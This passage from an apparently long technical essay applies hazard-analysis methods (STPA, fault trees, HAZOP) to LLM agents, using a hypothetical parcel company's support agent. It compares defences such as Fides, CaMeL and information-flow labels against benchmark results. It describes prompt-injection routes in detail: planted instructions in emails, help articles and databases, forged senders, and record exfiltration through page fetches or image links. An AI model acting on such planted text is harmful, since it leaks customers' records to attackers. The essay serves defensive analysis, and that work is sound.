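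Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", meaning that a command cannot be unsafe in a fifth way. The proof doesn't cover the contexts, which the analyst still has to think of, but the table makes some of them easier to find. When a command has parameters, Leveson and Thomas tell the analyst to check whether their values could be excessive, insufficient or in the wrong direction. The only parameter of `fetch_page` is the address, so the analyst has to consider which addresses would be unsafe, and can then easily think of one that contains a customer's name.

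### Why the agent would send the wrong email

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the outside world. At least four scenarios could put a customer's record in someone else's inbox:

- Planted text gives a stranger's address as the customer's new one, and the model acts on it as if the company had supplied it.
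- Two customers have the same name, and the agent reads the wrong record.
- A customer writes from an address that a colleague also uses, and nothing tells the agent.
- The agent uses the right address, but the company's mail server forwards the message to an old shared mailbox.

Only the first scenario involves an attacker. The parcel company's tree excluded the other three because its top event began with planted text.

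A fault-tree analyst could have chosen a broader top event. Fault trees can also cover harm that occurs when no part has failed. The *Fault Tree Handbook* includes a drawbridge that worked perfectly but rose at the wrong moment. Carlucci and colleagues were therefore too harsh when they passed over fault trees for tracing harm to the failure of individual parts and missing interactions between them. The more practical difference is that the rules for drawing gates do not prompt an analyst to ask what information the agent has about an address.

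The scenarios also add detail about $M$, the event in which the model follows planted text. The tree left $M$ undeveloped. In the control structure, one cause of $M$ is that the model has no reliable information about who wrote each sentence in its working text. But STPA can't establish whether supplying that information would be enough to prevent $M$. When Rahman and Kim separated instructions from data, many of their attacks still worked.

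To cover security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or obtain each piece of feedback. At the parcel company, the sender's address on an email is one such piece, and an attacker who forges it can open a case in the victim's name. The tree was based on the assumption that an attacker who opened a case would need the record of a customer outside it. With a forged sender, the victim is the customer in the case, so the agent can read the victim's record while handling it. If forging works for both the email and web routes, the number of minimal cut sets rises from twelve to eighteen. Limiting `read_record` to the customer whose case is open then leaves nine of them instead of three.

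### The calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA for their calendar agent, which resolves clashes after each change to a user's calendar. Its tools are `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. In the case described earlier, the agent moves a noon meeting with Bob to three o'clock with the user's agreement, and its notification email reveals the medical appointment that caused the clash.

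Doshi and colleagues began with the people the agent affects, including those who never use it. The user values privacy, and meeting attendees value timely notice of changes. They turned these values into losses, then into two requirements, and then into two specifications that software could check.

| Aim | Requirement | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user authorises it. | Event details, and anything derived from them, are private to people not attending the event. No `send_email` call may contain data that the recipient is not entitled to see. |
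| Notice | Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies all the other attendees. | One `send_email` call to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` call. |

The privacy specification restricts where data can go, and the notice specification restricts the order of calls. To enforce them, Doshi and colleagues propose four tiers. A blocklist stops unacceptable flows, such as private data entering an email. A "mustlist" requires certain calls, such as sending the emails after an update. An allowlist lets safe calls proceed without asking the user, and a confirmation tier asks the user about ambiguous or high-stakes cases. The tiers are meant to interrupt the user only when a decision could lead to a real loss, because people who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

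Software can't apply the privacy rule unless it knows which data is private. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that the Model Context Protocol require three labels: what a tool is capable of, whether data is confidential, and whether a tool's output is verified or untrusted. Each label would be a key-value pair. For example, an event title might have the value "private" under the key "confidentiality", and the software would then block it from any tool that can write externally. If the value were "unsure", the software could ask the user. The parcel company would need a trust label on each help article, because `search_articles` returns both articles staff wrote and articles the agent made from customers' emails.

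Doshi and colleagues tested the idea by describing the labelled framework in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. Alloy's analyser searches every possible case up to a chosen size for violations of a stated property. Their model included the steps of a run, the tools and the labelled messages between them. Without any policies, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data, for example in an external email. With the policies and confirmation steps in force, it found no leaks. Safe sequences were still possible, including one that rescheduled an event and emailed the participants.

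The bounded search is stronger evidence than a set of test attacks because it covers every sequence within the bound, including those no tester would have tried. But Doshi and colleagues claim more than the search shows when they write that violations "cannot occur with the given tools", since a longer sequence might still leak. The result also depends on correct labels and on a policy engine that checks every call. No such engine existed yet, and they planned to build one next. Their paper also goes from losses to requirements without showing a control structure, so it illustrates the first step of STPA much better than the other three.

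### Can the agent keep quiet and still notify people?

Doshi and colleagues suggest that a conservative policy could block `send_email` after `list_events`, so that no private event details get into emails. This is hard to reconcile with the duty to notify attendees. To resolve a clash, the agent would normally look at the calendar, move a meeting and tell the people attending it:

$$\texttt{list\_events} \rightarrow \texttt{update\_event} \rightarrow \texttt{send\_email}$$

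The blocklist forbids the third call, but the mustlist requires it. Once the agent has listed the events, it can't move any meeting with other attendees without breaking one of the rules. It can obey both only by leaving the scheduling clash unresolved, which means failing at its task.

If "after" means "immediately after", the rule allows the sequence because an update comes between the listing and the email. But the title of the medical appointment is still in the working text when the model writes to Bob, so the rule no longer protects it. Other software could instead find the clash and give the agent only the details of Bob's meeting. In the example conversation, though, the notice of the new appointment already contains its title, so the agent may see the title without calling `list_events`.

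Doshi and colleagues describe other options besides the conservative policy, and their check seems to have used a more flexible one, since the rescheduling sequence remained in Alloy. They also suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or using preapproved templates. Ordinary software could fill in a template with the meeting's title and its old and new times, which would let the agent notify Bob without writing anything itself.

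Even then, the privacy specification could be too strict. It treats anything derived from private information as private, and the agent chose three o'clock because of the medical appointment. Read literally, the specification bars the agent from telling Bob the new time of his own meeting. The user can release the time by confirming it, but that means another interruption. Deciding how far a label like "private" should spread is a general difficulty in information-flow control, which tracks data through a program and restricts where it can go.

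The parcel company faces a similar conflict when a customer forwards a neighbour's note about a missed delivery. The constraint derived earlier forbids having the customer's record and the neighbour's words in the same working text while the agent can send emails, so the agent cannot email the customer the new delivery date. The table for `send_email` shows this conflict because it lists both the missing email and the leaked record. A tree with only the leak at the top shows that removing `send_email` blocks one path to the leak, but not that it also stops emails the customer needs.

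### Guide words for the retrieval step

STPA concentrates on commands, but planted text often travels through a system as ordinary data. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) reports criticism that the security version of STPA leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to control and can miss confidentiality problems. In the paper's extension, the analyst draws functions and the data flowing between them instead of controllers and commands. The analyst then considers what happens if each function does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or runs at the wrong time. Yu and colleagues tried both versions on a Bluetooth car key and concluded that theirs identified more problems with information.

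The hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an older method, works directly on flows. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) traces it to the 1970s and describes its wide use in the process industries. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes it among the techniques that developers could apply to systems built on language models. A team first states what each part of a process should do. It then combines a property of that part with a guide word, such as "no", "more" or "less", to describe a departure from the intended behavior, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each departure and decides what to do about it.

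In the parcel company's retrieval step, `search_articles` should give the model complete guidance, written or approved by staff, that answers the current question. Three guide words are particularly useful here: "other than" (something else arrives instead), "as well as" (something extra arrives) and "part of" (something is missing).

| Guide word | Departure from the intention | Cause | Consequence | Possible control |
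|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other than | The search returns an outsider's instructions instead of company guidance. | `save_article` stored an attacker's email as a solved case. | The model may follow the instructions while handling another customer's case. | Staff approve each article before the agent can retrieve it. |
| As well as | The search returns the right guidance and a previous customer's address. | The saved case still contained the customer's details. | The agent may copy the address into its reply. | Software removes personal details before saving. |
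| Part of | The search returns "send the customer a copy of their record" without "after confirming their identity". | The software divided the article between the two phrases. | The agent may send a record to an impostor. | Software keeps each instruction together with its conditions. |

The first entry is the help-article chain again. The second involves no attacker, and the tree could not include it. The third needs an impostor but no planted text, and neither the tree nor the table for `send_email` included it. Staff wrote the article correctly and the search found it, but the software that splits documents into passages separated an instruction from its condition.

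The number of questions grows quickly. Applying six guide words to just one property of the request and result of each of six tools gives 72 questions. The paper on HAZOP–UML warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, so the results depend heavily on the team. Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP for their study because it assumes parts with a clear intended function and does not account for adversaries. The retrieval step has a clear enough function for the method to work, and a team can list attackers among the causes. Guide words are less useful for the model's decisions, because it is much harder to state exactly what the model should do next in every conversation.

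### Long lists and different diagrams

Critics of STPA object that it produces long lists without showing which entries matter most. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) support the method, but their paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* provides an example of the problem. They analysed a simple application that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to help draft the lists. For 20 groups of stakeholders, they identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They then designed controls for three. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten system-level hazards. The numbers differ partly because Hong and colleagues chose to include minor losses and people whom the application affects only indirectly. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that using a model for this work also adds a risk, since a tampered system description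 could steer the analysis.

Leveson and Thomas reply that every result traces back to a loss, so a company can rank its losses and give each result the rank of its loss. This would help the parcel company separate leaked records from late delivery notices. But this ranking can't order the four scenarios for a misdirected email, because all four lead to L1.

The results also depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards, but they argue that STPA records these judgements so that others can check them. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually matter little. If the analyst mislabels a command as feedback, the table of unsafe control actions will omit it, but the analyst will still consider what happens if that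 feedback is missing or delayed.

This defence is reasonable when the analyst has mislabelled an arrow, but weaker when the arrow is missing. If nobody at the parcel company knows that the chat program loads images automatically, the diagram will have no arrow from the chat program to an attacker's server, and relabelling the other arrows won't add one. The tree would have the same gap. An analyst can reduce this risk by watching the running system's network traffic before drawing either diagram.

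Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, answers the complaint that STPA is slow and bureaucratic by suggesting that a company concentrate on the losses it cares about most. The company would still need a detailed control structure, but it would write loss scenarios only for commands that could lead to those losses. He expects someone who already works in system safety to learn the method within a few weeks. Much of the analysis can also be reused. If the parcel company lets customers add delivery notes to their records, the analyst can find the arrow from `read_record` to the model and review the entries that depend on it, without starting again.

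Mylius's main evidence on how much work the analysis takes is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services and provides little evidence about attackers who change their methods in response to a defence. Mylius also lists 18 hazards for an AI agent working inside an AI company and works out loss scenarios for one of them. He based this demonstration on a published scenario rather than a deployed system, and he recommends a trial on a deployed system that would record the hours spent and the new hazards found.

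## What can be concluded when the model's behaviour is unknown?

The parcel company's tree left undeveloped the event $M$, in which the model follows planted text. If $M$ were a valve failure, the analyst could work from a short list of failure modes (sticking open, sticking closed or leaking) and from maintenance records showing how often they occur. With a conventional program, the analyst can read the source code and establish, for example, that no input will make a payroll program send an email, because nothing in the code can send one.

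Nobody can list a language model's failure modes by inspecting its billions of parameters. Its developers never specified what it should do with every possible text, and Doshi and colleagues say that the lack of explicit specifications makes errors in machine learning harder to predict. The input can be any text that fits in the model's context, so even a huge set of tests covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Earlier test results may also not apply if the provider replaces the model with a new version. The worst problem is that an attacker chooses the input and can keep rewording an email until the model complies. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points to computer vision, where inputs crafted to fool a model remain an unsolved problem after more than a decade of research.

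### From behaviour to reachability

An analyst who cannot predict what the model will do can assume that, once the model has read untrusted input, it could make any tool call it has permission to make, in any order and with any arguments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say designers must ensure that, once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings.

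What the model could do depends on connections and permissions, which an engineer can inspect. The analyst proceeds as follows.

1. List every separate working text in the system. A single agent has one per conversation, and a system with several models has more.
2. For each working text, list the sources that feed it, and mark those that an outsider could have written or altered.
3. List the calls that the model reading this text has permission to make, including exits that do not look like tools, such as image links.
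4. Mark a working text as controlled if an outsider's words can enter it directly, or through anything that another controlled working text can write to. Repeat until no new marks appear.
5. Treat every call permitted from a controlled working text as a call the attacker can make, and look for a route from a customer's record to an exit.

Write $C$ for the set of controlled working texts and $P(c)$ for the calls permitted from working text $c$. In the simplest case, the analyst has found a path to the loss if some $c$ satisfies

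$$c \in C, \qquad \texttt{read\_record} \in P(c), \qquad P(c) \cap \text{Sinks} \neq \varnothing$$

A record may also pass from one working text to another that has the exit, so analysts trace records through the system the same way they trace planted text.

The support agent fails this test immediately. Emails, web pages and help articles all feed one working text, and from there the model can read records and use three exits. In the tree, the assumption amounts to setting $M$ to true:

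$$T = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3)\,R\,(X_1 + X_2 + X_3)$$

The nine minimal cut sets remain, but each now has three events instead of four. $M$ also disappears from the blocking sets, so buying a model that resists injection better does not improve the company's result in this analysis.

Finding a path shows that nothing in the system's construction prevents the loss, but not how often the loss would happen. Finding no path is a much stronger result, because it holds for every wording of the attack and every version of the model, provided the analyst's map of sources, exits and permissions is correct.

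### A reader that cannot open records

Suppose the company splits the agent in two. One model, the reader, opens emails and the pages they link to, but cannot call `read_record`. A second model, the answerer, can read records and send replies but never sees an email. This design may still be unsafe because the reader has to pass something to the answerer.

| What the reader passes on | Can an outsider's instructions reach the answerer? | What the attacker can still do |
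|---|---|---|
| A summary in its own words | Yes | Everything possible with the undivided agent, if the instructions survive the summary |
| A request type from a fixed list and a ten-digit parcel number | Not by this route | Choose the type and the number |

Under the worst-case assumption, the attacker controls everything the reader writes, so a free-text summary puts the answerer's working text in $C$. The summary only adds a link to the chain. If the reader fills in the form instead, ordinary software can reject any entry that is neither a listed option nor a number, so no sentence the reader writes reaches the answerer.

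The attacker can still enter a stranger's parcel number. If the answerer sends the details to whoever wrote in, the attacker receives the stranger's record, even though the answerer has followed no planted instruction. The company therefore also needs software to check that the parcel belongs to the sender and that the sender's address is genuine. It must also block attacks through help articles, for example by letting the answerer search only articles that staff have approved. A request such as "leave it at number 9 unless it's raining" matches no entry on the list, so the customer has to wait for a member of staff.

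Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that limit what planted text can affect. The divided support agent resembles the fourth, which Willison proposed in 2023.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results. | The choice of action, if the text is in the request itself |
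| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data. | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model examines each document and returns something restricted, such as yes or no. | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools without seeing untrusted text. Another reads the text and has no tools. | The values that the second model extracts |
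| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted data. | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply. | The first step, such as a database query |

For a customer-service chatbot, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" suggests the action selector and context minimisation. The parcel company could use these patterns to answer "where is my parcel?", but an action selector could not look at a photograph of a crushed box and decide what to do about it. This limit is intentional. The paper considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and asks instead which narrower agents could be both useful and safe.

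### Fides and labels on data

Whereas a fixed design sets in advance where data can go, information-flow control determines this at each call. It attaches labels to data and checks them in software that the model cannot influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents in Fides, a system built at Microsoft.

Each piece of data in Fides has two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When a model produces something from several inputs, the software cannot tell which of them mattered, so it combines their labels cautiously. The result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and its permitted readers are the people who may read every input:

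$$\text{readers}(x, y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

Before running a tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy permits a consequential call only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

The second policy stops the damage-report chain. Each of the three records has one permitted reader outside the company, the customer it describes. Once all three are in the working text, no one outside the company may read it, so the software refuses to send anything composed from that text to the attacker's server, however the page words its instructions. The policy would also block a record sent to the wrong customer by mistake.

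The support agent has more trouble working under the first policy, because every case begins with an untrusted email. Fides reduces this problem by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, so its working text stays trusted. It can pass the name to a tool or to a second model that has no tools. It can also request a restricted answer from the second model, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes or no gives the attacker one bit of influence, which a company may decide to accept.

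Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. They used GPT-4o and planted instructions that named the agent's tools. After discarding cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly, they counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent without policy checks. With checks, neither the basic agent nor Fides had any. The checks stopped the attacks, while Fides's variables mainly affected how many ordinary tasks the agent could still finish.

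| Tasks completed with no attack (%) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Fides did worse than the basic agent on the travel tasks because most of them broke no policy and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead over the basic agent with checks rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

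The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field in the benchmark's data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This meant that no attack could come through a field they had overlooked. A company that had to label its own data could overlook a field, and an attacker might get in through it.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) separates the plan from untrusted data more strictly. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request. A second model, with no tools, extracts whatever the program needs from untrusted text. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks each tool call against a policy. Planted text can influence which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a new tool call.

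Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the protection from the fixed plan and the policy checks separately by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each, make 144 pairs. In 97 of the pairs, the attack needs a call that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain, so the fixed plan should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contains the calls the attacker wants. Without policy checks, CaMeL running on one model resisted 138 of 141 attacks in this harder group. With the checks, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs, about half as many as without them.

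Two attacks of the supposedly easy kind also succeeded when the checks were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so the file's author could choose any tool even though the plan was fixed.

CaMeL's protection of a single agent can disappear when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL with no additional policies. An orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, and a notification agent was to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the orchestrator then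 put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats requests as trusted and so wrote a plan that included the email.

The parcel company's reader would do the same thing by passing on a free-text summary. An analyst who assumes the worst case can find the problem before anyone builds the system, because an outsider's words can reach the privileged model's working text through another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix it by sending instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. A company could easily have concluded from the 0.2% that protecting each agent was enough, even though an attack designed to exploit the gap got through.

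### Does the assumption condemn every useful agent?

Critics object that the worst-case assumption flags almost every useful agent. A customer service agent has to read what strangers write and act on it, so a path from source to sink is almost unavoidable. The assumption also treats a model that almost never follows planted text the same as one that always does.

The task losses above support the critics, and so does a survey by Wang and colleagues. They tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions made it cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

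Labels also tend to spread, as the "private" label did to the new time of Bob's meeting. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it without a language model. They generated tasks of interdependent tool calls, divided the calls among agents connected in different ways, and measured the share of calls that ended up with the restrictive label. Labels spread less when agents were connected directly, because data did not pass through intermediaries, and when sensitive tools were kept on a few agents. Adding agents also reduced the spread, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

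Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone cannot prevent the loss of usefulness and agents also need ways to remove labels safely. Their simulation could not remove labels, so some label creep was inevitable. They also counted restricted calls as lost usefulness, although a policy might have permitted many of them. The simulation is better evidence of which arrangements spread labels least than of how many tasks a real company would lose.

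Defenders of the assumption reply, as Willison does about filters, that a persistent attacker needs only one success and can send the parcel company another email for free. Some of the lost tasks are also ones no agent could do safely. Garby and colleagues quote this explanation from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which describes a system that enforces similar rules through a programming language's type system. The paper reports that its system completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on, but Garby and colleagues cite a much smaller lead from the same work, 8 tasks out of 21 against 7.

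A further defence of such controls is that the usual comparison is unfair. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note that commercial agents without them ask a person to approve consequential actions. Tests that count an undefended agent's task as completed leave out those interruptions. Kolluri and colleagues counted them on AgentDojo with the model o3-mini. The ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over all the tasks it completed, and Fides needed about 19. Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies while it plans and can avoid some violations. It finished 59.1% of tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for the ordinary agent.

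Other researchers try to recover lost tasks by making the labels less cautious. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the others. On one agent, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. That trade-off may be worthwhile, but it relies on an estimate of the model's behaviour, which the worst-case assumption was meant to avoid. *APPA* (2026) avoids some label creep in a different way. The agent reads restricted data in a temporary branch of the conversation and returns only a result in a fixed format, so the main conversation keeps its original label. *APPA* completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

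The defenders have the better case where a loss is unacceptable and attempts take little effort, as with customers' records. The critics are right that a bare list of reachable losses is not much help, since it would be almost the same for every customer-service agent. But the company can keep using an agent that has a path on that list. If software checks the recipient against the record's permitted readers, the support agent can still read emails, look up parcels and write replies.

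### What gets past the checks

Labels control where data goes, but planted text can still make the data false. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule. Labels would also not stop the agent from emailing a customer the fraudulent delivery fee described earlier, because the customer is allowed to receive the message.

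Planted text can also make an agent do nothing. Costa and colleagues mention an email that instructs the summarising model to produce an empty summary. Rules about permitted calls cannot prevent this kind of loss, because the agent either makes no call or makes one with no content. If customers must hear about changed deliveries, the company should have ordinary software send the notices.

In a branch steering attack, the attacker supplies data that sends an approved plan down a harmful branch, without adding any instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the attack for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, which a forged image can mislead into treating a condition as true. A policy is hard to write for these agents because a click can't be judged without knowing what is under the pointer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*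 (2026) extends the definition to data that sets the arguments of an approved call. The stranger's parcel number in the reader's form is an example of this second type.

Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, which always checks labels but can explicitly mark chosen data as trusted. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to mark data as trusted, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of the same kind. CaMeL's developers had already excluded this case from what their system defends against, much as He and colleagues excluded the to-do list that strangers can edit.

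All these systems depend on someone labelling the data and the exits correctly. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although people may have shared it more widely. By default, they also treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. If the parcel company did that, or listed the customer as the only recipient of a chat message, the image link in the help-article chain would pass because the analyst had not counted the attacker's server as a recipient. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), it is also unsettled how finely to label a working text that mixes several sources.

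Even correct labels can miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. Suppose the support agent opens a sender's link only when the parcel is insured. The request for the page contains no record, yet the sender learns that the customer has insurance. Costa and colleagues left such implicit flows out of their guarantee because blocking them all would forbid too much. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared Fides-style tracking with a new tracker on 400 scenarios. The Fides-style tracker missed 23 of 40 implicit flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no information had flowed. On the same cases, the new tracker missed three flows and raised one false alarm.

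The enforcing software can itself be faulty. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. In their short example program, a secret bank balance determines whether a line that would change a variable runs. When the program skips that line, the variable keeps its public label although its value now depends on the balance, and a later line uses it to decide whether to send an email. In a second leak, an attempt that the policy blocks reveals one bit about the secret. CaMeL retries failed attempts in a loop that it does not track, so an attacker could extract the whole secret bit by bit. Randori runs on an interpreter for which Garby and colleagues have machine-checked proofs that rule out the first kind of fault. The proofs assume that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put checks on the exits, and they do not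 cover data that a plan has wrongly marked as trusted.

When the software cannot decide, it usually asks a person, who may approve without reading. The tests of Prudentia do not measure how often that happens, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would stop every malicious call. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for an entire email instead of approving each action. This replaces ten interruptions with one for a to-do list of ten items, but if an attacker wrote the list, one careless click approves all ten. The parcel company's software would have to hold any doubtful reply overnight until staff arrived.

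## How fast do the paths multiply, and how can their number be contained?

The parcel company's analyst could read a list of twelve or twenty minimal cut sets in an afternoon. More tools or longer chains soon make such a list too long to read. If an agent has $n$ tools and can call them in any order, with repeats, the number of different sequences of one to five calls is

$$n + n^2 + n^3 + n^4 + n^5$$

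The support agent's six tools give 9,330 sequences, and twenty tools would give 3,368,420. An analyst who spent one minute on each sequence would need about four working weeks for six tools and about 28 years for twenty.

Many of these sequences are the same attack with extra steps. If a planted email is already in the working text, a record can leave in any sequence where the agent calls `read_record` and later calls `send_email`, `fetch_page` or `reply_in_chat`. This is true of 3,654 of the 9,330 sequences. The shortest have only those two calls, and the others add steps, such as searching the help articles, before, between or after them. A tree leaves out order and repetition, so it reduces all 3,654 to three minimal cut sets, one for each exit.

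### What makes the count larger

The formula treats all calls to one tool as identical, but in the damage-report chain only the second `fetch_page` call carries customers' details. If the analyst distinguished ten kinds of argument for each of the six tools, there would be 60 different calls and nearly 791 million sequences. But `fetch_page` accepts any address, so the number of possible arguments has no useful limit.

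With several agents, the order in which they act also matters. If two agents share the help articles and each makes five calls, there are 252 ways to interleave the calls. The help-article chain works only if one agent saves the article before the other searches for it.

Developers can also connect new tools to an agent already in use. A twenty-first tool adds 919,885 sequences of up to five calls, so a complete analysis may have a large gap within hours.

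### A loop through the help articles

Memory causes a different problem by letting a chain return to where it started. In the help-article chain, `save_article` stores an outsider's words and `search_articles` brings them back in a later session. The agent may then save the new case as another article that repeats those words.

A tree can't contain this loop, because each event in a tree sits above its causes. Here planted text in the working text leads to planted text in an article, which leads to planted text in the working text. An analyst who drew this literally would never reach the bottom of the branch. The remedy is to unroll the loop by giving each session its own events. Let $W_n$ mean that planted text is in the working text in session $n$, and $D_n$ that an email brings it in during that session. Let $A_{m,n}$ mean that the agent saves the text in an article in session $m$ and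 retrieves it in session $n$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
W_1 &= D_1\\
W_2 &= D_2 + D_1A_{1,2}\\
W_3 &= D_3 + D_2A_{2,3} + D_1A_{1,3} + D_1A_{1,2}A_{2,3}
\end{aligned}$$

The number of routes doubles with every session and reaches 512 by the tenth.

Most of the longer routes add nothing new to the analysis, but the last term for $W_3$, in which the agent copies one article into a second, shows how planted text can outlast a deletion rule. If the company deletes every article after thirty days, and the agent retrieves an article on day 29 and saves a copy, the planted text lasts until day 59, and another copy can extend it again. An analyst using a tree with only one save and one retrieval would put the limit at thirty days. Keeping outsiders' words out of articles altogether would remove every term except the emails. The analyst can stop unrolling when another session adds only longer versions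 of routes that the controls already block.

### The cost of listing minimal cut sets

The number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. If an attack has ten stages and the attacker can complete each in three ways, the tree has 30 basic events but $3^{10}$, or 59,049, minimal cut sets. Each further such stage triples the number. A better algorithm would not help an analyst who wants the full list, because it would still have to write out every set.

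The same tree has only ten blocking sets, each made up of the three ways to complete one stage. A company that wants to know what to close can calculate these directly, without listing the attacks. Other trees have few minimal cut sets but many blocking sets. If any of ten separate routes can cause the loss and each route needs three events of its own, there are ten minimal cut sets and 59,049 blocking sets.

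Finding only the smallest minimal cut set is easy if each event appears once in the tree. The analyst works upwards, adding sizes at each AND gate and keeping the smallest at each OR gate, much as Schneier does with costs. This method can fail when an event appears in several branches, because it may count the event more than once although the attacker needs to achieve it only once. The general task then includes the hitting set problem, which asks for the fewest items that include at least one member of every group on a list. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, but a computer can expand the support agent's tree immediately.

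### Grouping tools by what they can do

An analyst can shorten the list of paths by replacing individual tools with a few capabilities. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses three for attacks that steal private data. Ingestion tools bring in text that an outsider could have written, privacy tools read private data, and network tools send text out. The analyst then checks whether an agent has all three capabilities, however many tools it has.

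Zhao and colleagues applied this scheme to 12,230 tools on 1,360 Model Context Protocol servers, which they collected from three public directories. A language model labelled the tools' capabilities from their descriptions and input formats, and three reviewers checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky. Against the reviewers' labels, the model had a precision of 85.5% and a recall of 98.0%, so about one in seven of the labels it assigned was wrong, and it missed about one in fifty of those it should have assigned. These percentages measure how well the model sorted tools by their descriptions, not how often the tools combine into a working attack.

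Grouping tools by capability misses any capability that has no group. The parcel company's `save_article` does not fetch outside text, read private records or send data out, so it fits none of the three groups. `search_articles` searches the company's own articles, so an analyst reading its description would have little reason to label it an ingestion tool. If both tools go unlabelled, the analysis misses the help-article chain. Adding a fourth group, for tools that write to a store the agent later reads, would restore the chain to the analysis.

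Coarser groups lose more detail. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) models a chained attack as a path through five nodes: the user's input, the agent's configuration, the execution of a tool, its output and the final response. The number of nodes stays at five however many tools the agent has. But the model gives leaks through `send_email` and `fetch_page` the same path, although the company would need different controls to stop them.

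### Checking pairs and joining them

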